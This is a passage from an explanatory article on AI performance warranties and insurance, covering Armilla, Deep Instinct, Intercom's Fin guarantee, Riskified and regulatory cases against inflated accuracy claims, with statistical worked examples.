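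Armilla's liability insurance, by contrast, applies when someone outside the insured company claims to have suffered a loss. In our factory, 61 errors in March trigger the performance warranty even if none causes damage. In a month with only ten errors, the warranty pays nothing, but a cracked part that destroys a customer's machine could still lead to a liability claim.

Armilla launched this insurance with the insurer Chaucer in 2025. Insurance Journal reported that it grew out of an earlier warranty-style product, in response to demand for broader protection. It now covers up to $25 million per insured company and $5 million per model. The two kinds of cover can overlap. In one of Armilla's scenarios, an AI agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy and places orders with the wrong suppliers, and the liability policy pays the clients who claim their extra costs.

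### How much have the providers published?

The table compares the terms of the performance guarantees. The liability insurance is left out because it has a different trigger.

| Term | Mosaic with aiSure | Deep Instinct, false alarms | Deep Instinct, ransomware | MKIII | Armilla's warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Set in each policy | False alarms on Windows program files | Attack that the software fails to stop | Accuracy of default predictions; exact measure unpublished | Set in each contract |
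| Threshold | Set in each policy, such as 98% of frauds caught | 0.1 per purchased device per quarter | One attack | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Source of labels | Real outcomes | Customer's evidence, judged by Deep Instinct | Customer's evidence, judged by Deep Instinct | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Period | Unpublished | Two consecutive quarters | Any time in a one-year term | Unpublished | Unpublished |
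| Distribution shift | Unpublished | No general exclusion, but most software companies are ineligible | No general exclusion, but most software companies are ineligible | Covered, according to Munich Re | Unpublished |
| Attack | Unpublished | Excludes alarms caused by cyber incidents | Covered, except for insiders and acts of war | Instnt insures identity fraud separately | Jailbreaking in one example |
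| Model updates | Unpublished | Same limit; customer must install them | Covered; customer must install them | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Other exclusions | Unpublished | Files marked as safe, power cuts, altered devices | Ransom, lost business, hardware | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Remedy | Financial losses, up to €15 million | Part of the fee, up to 150% of a year's fees | Recovery costs, up to $3 million a year | Losses from wrong predictions; limit unpublished | Compensation; amount unpublished |

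Only Deep Instinct has published a full contract, and a customer of the others would have to ask for most of these terms.

None of these public documents says that a conformal or PAC-style bound supports a threshold or a price. Munich Re comes closest, saying that it has developed methods for pricing AI performance risk automatically and referring readers to two research papers. One, by Ghandwani and colleagues, is about estimating a classifier's error rate, and the other is about "distribution-free risk assessment" for numerical predictions. Munich Re doesn't say that any policy relies on either paper.

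A distribution-free bound would be difficult to obtain for Deep Instinct's false-alarm promise. If each device in each quarter is one case and the loss is its number of false alarms, the loss has no upper limit, so no useful bound exists without further assumptions. The devices are also not independent, since wrongly flagging one popular program can cause false alarms on all of them on the same day.

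### Why insurers can manage without a bound

An insurer can cover concept shift, attacks and undisclosed updates even if no theorem covers them. It needs a reasonable estimate of how often they will cause losses, a limit on each payment, and enough capital to stay solvent in a year of heavy losses.

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, and each has a 5% chance per year of paying out its full limit of €1 million. The expected payout is €5 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total exceeds €11 million in fewer than one year in 200. The insurer can then cover almost every outcome with its premiums and a few million euros of capital, without knowing which systems will fail.

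Now suppose that all 100 sellers use the same general-purpose model, and that a faulty update makes all of them miss their thresholds once in 100 years on average. In the other years, each policy has a 4.04% chance of paying, so its overall chance is still 5% and the expected total is still €5 million. But the insurer now needs €100 million instead of €11 million to cover its claims in all but one year in 200.

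More customers would not solve this. If σ is the standard deviation of the payment on one policy, ρ is the correlation between any two policies and N is the number of policies, the standard deviation of the average payment is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With independent policies, ρ is 0, and increasing the number of policies from 100 to 10,000 reduces this figure from about €22,000 to €2,200. In the shared-model example, ρ is about 0.19, and the same increase reduces the figure only from about €97,000 to €95,000.

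The same problem exists within a single policy. Prosiegel compares an insured model to a portfolio of predictions, with the insurer covering errors above the expected number. Luck on individual parts tends to even out over many months, but as Munich Re notes on its product page, an AI system keeps making the same mistakes until someone corrects them. If an unlucky calibration set or a new alloy has raised the factory's error rate to 8%, the observed rate will settle near 8% as the factory sorts more parts.

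Insurers can limit their losses by capping payments and by spreading their policies across different underlying models. Armilla's limit of $5 million per model caps what one customer can claim for one system, but 100 customers with the same underlying model could still claim at once. To prevent that, an insurer has to know which models its customers use. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that insurers generally cannot see which models customers use or check whether the safeguards they describe exist.

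### The market in 2026

Performance guarantees are one part of an unsettled insurance market. In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the American research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, based on insurers' regulatory filings, lawsuits, state laws and databases of AI incidents. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they divide insurers into three groups.

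Some insurers exclude AI losses. ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, although RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies even to a company's public statements about its AI. A second group, which includes Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL, explicitly covers some AI losses. The third and largest group has policies that neither cover nor exclude AI by name. Their customers may have valid claims, but RAND expects more disputes over them.

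The records RAND examined do little to help insurers price an accuracy warranty. Sixty percent of the 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, and 84% of the 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither figure helps predict how often a defect detector will miss its target, so an insurer has to rely mainly on each model's own record.

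RAND also warns that losses can accumulate across many customers. This could happen if a widely used model fails, an attacker exploits the same weakness in many systems, or a court rules that a common practice is unlawful. A warranty with a narrow trigger, such as the number of misclassified parts, would avoid most of the legal risk but remain exposed to model failures and attacks.

Customers may also differ in ways that insurers can't see. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, companies that had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. This could be adverse selection, or those companies may have learned how much a failure costs.

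*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Mosaic's limit of €15 million and Armilla's of $25 million are far lower.

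## What do vendors' own guarantees and accuracy claims show?

A seller can also guarantee its product without mentioning an insurer. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, makes two promises about Fin, an AI agent that answers questions by chat, email and phone. Under Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, a large company that joins the "Success Program" receives $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of its conversations. Separately, any eligible new buyer who is unhappy within 90 days can get its fees back, up to $1 million. Only the 65% promise is a performance warranty in the sense used so far, because the refund doesn't depend on how well Fin performs. (Below, "buyer" means the company that pays for Fin, and "user" means a person who writes to it.)

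### One million dollars below 65%

According to Faughnan's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, the Success Program is for buyers in North America or Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. They must apply, use Fin with Intercom's own helpdesk software or Zendesk's, and not have taken another promotional offer. The 65% resolution rate covers only live chat and email. Intercom chose that figure because its studies found that human staff resolve conversations at the same rate.

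With this many conversations, luck hardly matters. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of a 65% rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35/250,000) ≈ 0.1 percentage points.

A system with a true rate of 65.3% would fall below the threshold in only about one month in 1,000. In practice the conversations are not quite independent, since one outdated help article can spoil thousands of answers. But even a standard error ten times as large would be only one point, and the definition of a resolution can easily move the rate by more than that.

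According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin has resolved a conversation if, after its last answer, the user either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk, a conversation counts as resolved if the user doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer, according to Intercom's *Fin pricing*. A conversation therefore counts as resolved when a user gets a useless answer and leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. On Intercom's own helpdesk, a conversation can count as resolved even if the user has asked for a human, provided the system first asks for more details and the user doesn't reply.

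Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the user later returns to it for more help. This catches some failures, but probably not those where the user phones instead or switches to another company.

Suppose that Fin has a 70% resolution rate, made up of 30 percentage points of confirmed resolutions and 40 of assumed ones. If a quarter of the assumed resolutions were failures, Fin solved the problem in only 60% of conversations, but the buyer gets nothing. Intercom's own *AI Resolution Rate* criticises a rival measure, the "containment rate", for counting users who receive a vague answer and leave, but assumed resolutions can include the same users.

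### Which conversations count?

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations Intercom includes in the denominator. In the summer of 2026, it stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but never had the opportunity to answer, for example because the buyer had set it to send that topic to a human. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company where Fin was active in 750 conversations, had the opportunity to answer in 500, and resolved 250. The new method raised the company's resolution rate from 33% to 50% without any change in what Fin did.

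For a buyer in the Success Program, a much smaller adjustment could determine whether Intercom pays. If Fin is active in 200,000 conversations and resolves 120,000, the rate is 60% and Intercom owes $1 million. Excluding 20,000 conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer would raise the rate to 67% (120,000/180,000), and Intercom would owe nothing.

The new definition is well justified because the buyer writes the rules for sending conversations to humans. Under the old definition, a buyer close to the threshold could earn $1 million by sending a few more. Under the new one, sending difficult topics to humans tends to raise the rate. But Intercom does not specify in its public description of the programme which definition applies, so a buyer who joined before the change would need to ask.

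Since a further change in March 2026, buyers also pay when Fin completes a procedure that they designed to end with a human taking over, according to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* (2026). Intercom bills this handoff as a success but doesn't count it as a resolution, so a buyer can't work out the warranted resolution rate from its invoices.

Other sellers set similar limits. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* excludes conversations outside the procedures agreed at the start, those affected by another company's outage, and those that took place while the buyer had the AI sending users to a human. Fini (2025) offers a 90-day money-back guarantee to companies with at least a million tickets a year, and requires 100,000 conversations handled by its AI. Estimating a 65% rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes only about 9,000 independent conversations.

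### Who gets the offer?

Intercom reports that Fin's average resolution rate is 76%, 11 points above the threshold. The average doesn't show how many buyers are below 65%, and one customer seems to be close to that level. Intercom quotes an executive at Lightspeed as saying that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations. Whether a buyer with that result would receive $1 million depends on the details above.

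The application also lets Intercom review a buyer's questions before it accepts the risk. If it admits mainly companies with simple, repetitive questions, it will rarely have to pay, and the guarantee will be weak evidence of how Fin would perform elsewhere. The same would be true if the seller in our factory example offered its warranty only to factories without shiny steel.

For a buyer just above the minimum size, $1 million is a substantial remedy. At the list price of $0.99 per resolution, which large buyers may negotiate, resolving 65% of 250,000 conversations costs about $161,000 a month, so the payment equals roughly six months of fees. But the payment is all or nothing, so a dispute over 500 conversations a month, the difference between 64.9% and 65.1%, could decide whether the buyer receives the whole $1 million. On its public pages, Intercom doesn't name an outside auditor to settle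 such a dispute or state how long the rate must stay below 65%.

### The refund has no threshold

The 90-day refund avoids these disputes because the buyer's own dissatisfaction triggers it. Under the legal terms in Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), the buyer must use Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and cancel in writing within 90 days. Intercom then returns or waives the fees for resolutions in that period. Buyers on start-up and other promotional plans don't qualify.

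The $1 million is a cap on the refund, and few buyers will get near it. At the list price, a buyer would have to pay for about a million resolutions in 90 days to reach it. A buyer that stops after 250 conversations can get back at most about $250. The refund does not cover damage caused by wrong answers.

The offer is "no questions asked", but Intercom reserves the right to reject requests made in bad faith and to withdraw the offer at any time. It is also unclear who is eligible. The legal terms limit the offer to new Intercom customers, while another version of the help page, Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, requires only that the customer be new to Fin. A company that already uses Intercom's helpdesk and adds Fin should confirm that it qualifies before relying on the refund.

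### Paying for each fraudulent order

Some companies that screen online orders for fraud offer another kind of guarantee. The screening company's model approves or declines each order a merchant sends, and the company bears the loss if an approved order turns out to be fraudulent. Riskified sells such a guarantee, according to *Riskified Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

A chargeback triggers the guarantee. When a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank agrees, the bank takes the money back from the merchant. The label comes from outsiders, which is an advantage over Fin's assumed resolutions, but it can be wrong. Riskified's annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*) describes "friendly fraud", in which a genuine customer disputes a payment to avoid the trouble of returning the goods. A guarantee has to specify whether it covers those cases.

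Riskified tracks its losses with the chargebacks-to-billings ratio, its chargeback expenses divided by the amounts it bills merchants. Suppose a merchant's approved orders total $1 million a month and the fee is 0.5%, or $5,000. The table compares reimbursement for every fraudulent order with a warranty that pays a fixed $5,000 if fraud exceeds 0.5% of the value of approved orders.

| Fraud, as a share of approved value | Fraud losses | Chargebacks-to-billings ratio with full reimbursement | Merchant's loss with full reimbursement | Merchant's loss with the fixed warranty |
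|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2,000 | 40% | $0 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | $4,000 | 80% | $0 | $4,000 |
| 0.8% | $8,000 | 160% | $0 | $3,000 |

Reimbursement protects the merchant at any fraud rate, but the screening company doesn't promise a particular rate. Fraud could double without a breach, as long as the company pays. The parties don't have to agree on a threshold or decide whether a bad month was due to chance or a worse model. A statistical guarantee on the average suits this arrangement, as it does a payment of €20 for each wrong part.

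If a criminal gang finds a new kind of order that the model wrongly approves, the screening company immediately becomes liable for the value of every such order, although it may not learn of the losses until cardholders check their statements. The average loss from before the attack is then a poor guide to later losses. Riskified lists fluctuations in its chargebacks-to-billings ratio among its business risks, along with the accuracy of its AI and shopping by AI agents. It also lists changes in how insurance law applies, a relevant risk for a company that takes on other companies' losses.

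The easiest way for a screening company to respond to an attack is to decline more orders, but the merchant then loses profit on genuine sales. Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 orders of $100 each, with a 1% chance of fraud and a $20 profit on each genuine sale. If the screening company approves them all, it earns $500 in fees and expects to repay $1,000, so it will prefer to decline them all. The merchant then loses $19,800 in profit on 990 genuine sales. Even without a guarantee, the merchant would be better off accepting every order and losing $800 worth of goods to fraud.

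These mistakes don't lead to chargebacks, because a declined order has no payment to dispute. Riskified does measure its approval rate, the share of order value that it approves. A merchant needs a minimum approval rate in the contract for the same reason that the factory needs a cap on referrals.

### A 98% claim based on the wrong text

Many sellers advertise an accuracy figure but offer no remedy if the product falls short of it. Workado claimed that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in 2025.

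The 98.3% came from a real test on academic text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and Workado had not tested the detector on that. When the students tested non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

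This is the exchangeability failure described in earlier sections. A conformal or PAC-style bound computed from those abstracts would have been just as misleading for a marketing firm, even if the mathematics were correct.

When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text and compared the product to a coin toss, but in the complaint 53.2% is the detection rate for AI-written text. If the 74.5% overall accuracy comes from the same test and half the texts were AI-written, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human-written ones, far more than a coin toss would. Its overall accuracy would then be about 92% where a tenth of the texts are AI-written and 57% where nine-tenths are. A warranty on such a product should set separate limits on how often it misses AI-written text and how often it flags human-written text as AI.

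Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order includes no fine or refunds. Workado must email its customers about the settlement and send FTC staff compliance reports for several years. It may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation.

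The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to keep its test data, the share of each class in that data, and documents on how it kept training and test data separate. Workado must also record why it thinks the test data suit the expected uses. These record-keeping terms are the most useful part of the order for anyone drafting a warranty. A buyer could ask any seller for the same records before signing.

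Buyers of Workado's products may not get to see the evidence for its claims. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice inviting public comments, described a requirement that Workado publish a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order mentions such a provision but doesn't contain it, and the FTC's announcement of the final order doesn't list it.

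### Fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a system that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI made up. The Texas Attorney General (2024) investigated the claim and announced a settlement that September. According to the announcement, at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the system with patient data. The investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", but the announcement doesn't include a corrected rate or the evidence for that finding.

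Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It denies wrongdoing and stands by its figure. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it pointed out that the agreement carries no financial penalty and ends after five years. It also noted that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, so Pieces had developed its own.

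There is too little published evidence for an outsider to tell who is right. To certify the claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would need about 300,000 independent cases with no severe hallucinations. If each case is a summary that takes a clinician five minutes to check, checking them all would take 25,000 hours.

The definition matters here too. If 1% of summaries contain a hallucination and the company's scale rates one in 1,000 of those as severe, the severe rate is 1 in 100,000. Neither the announcement nor the company's reply specifies what the 100,000 refers to. If it means sentences and a summary has 20 of them, the limit is one severe hallucination in 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day could then expect one every five days, compared with one every 100 days if the 100,000 refers to summaries.

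### When an advertised figure is binding

An advertised figure can be a warranty. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a factual statement about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to intend this or use the word "guarantee". Praise alone doesn't create a warranty, so "98.3% accuracy" is much more likely to be one than "the best-performing AI agent".

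A buyer of AI may still have trouble enforcing an advertised claim under the code, which covers goods. Courts have disagreed about when software counts as goods, especially software that runs on the seller's computers. The written contract may also state that it replaces all earlier promises, which can prevent the buyer from using an advertisement as evidence. A buyer who relies on an advertised figure should therefore have that figure and its test conditions written into the contract.

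Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires sellers of "high-risk" systems to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and an ordinary customer-service agent would not normally count as high-risk. The Act does not require a particular error rate, or require sellers to pay customers when a system falls short of its declared accuracy.

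As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 at the latest for the second, so a seller should check the Act's current text.
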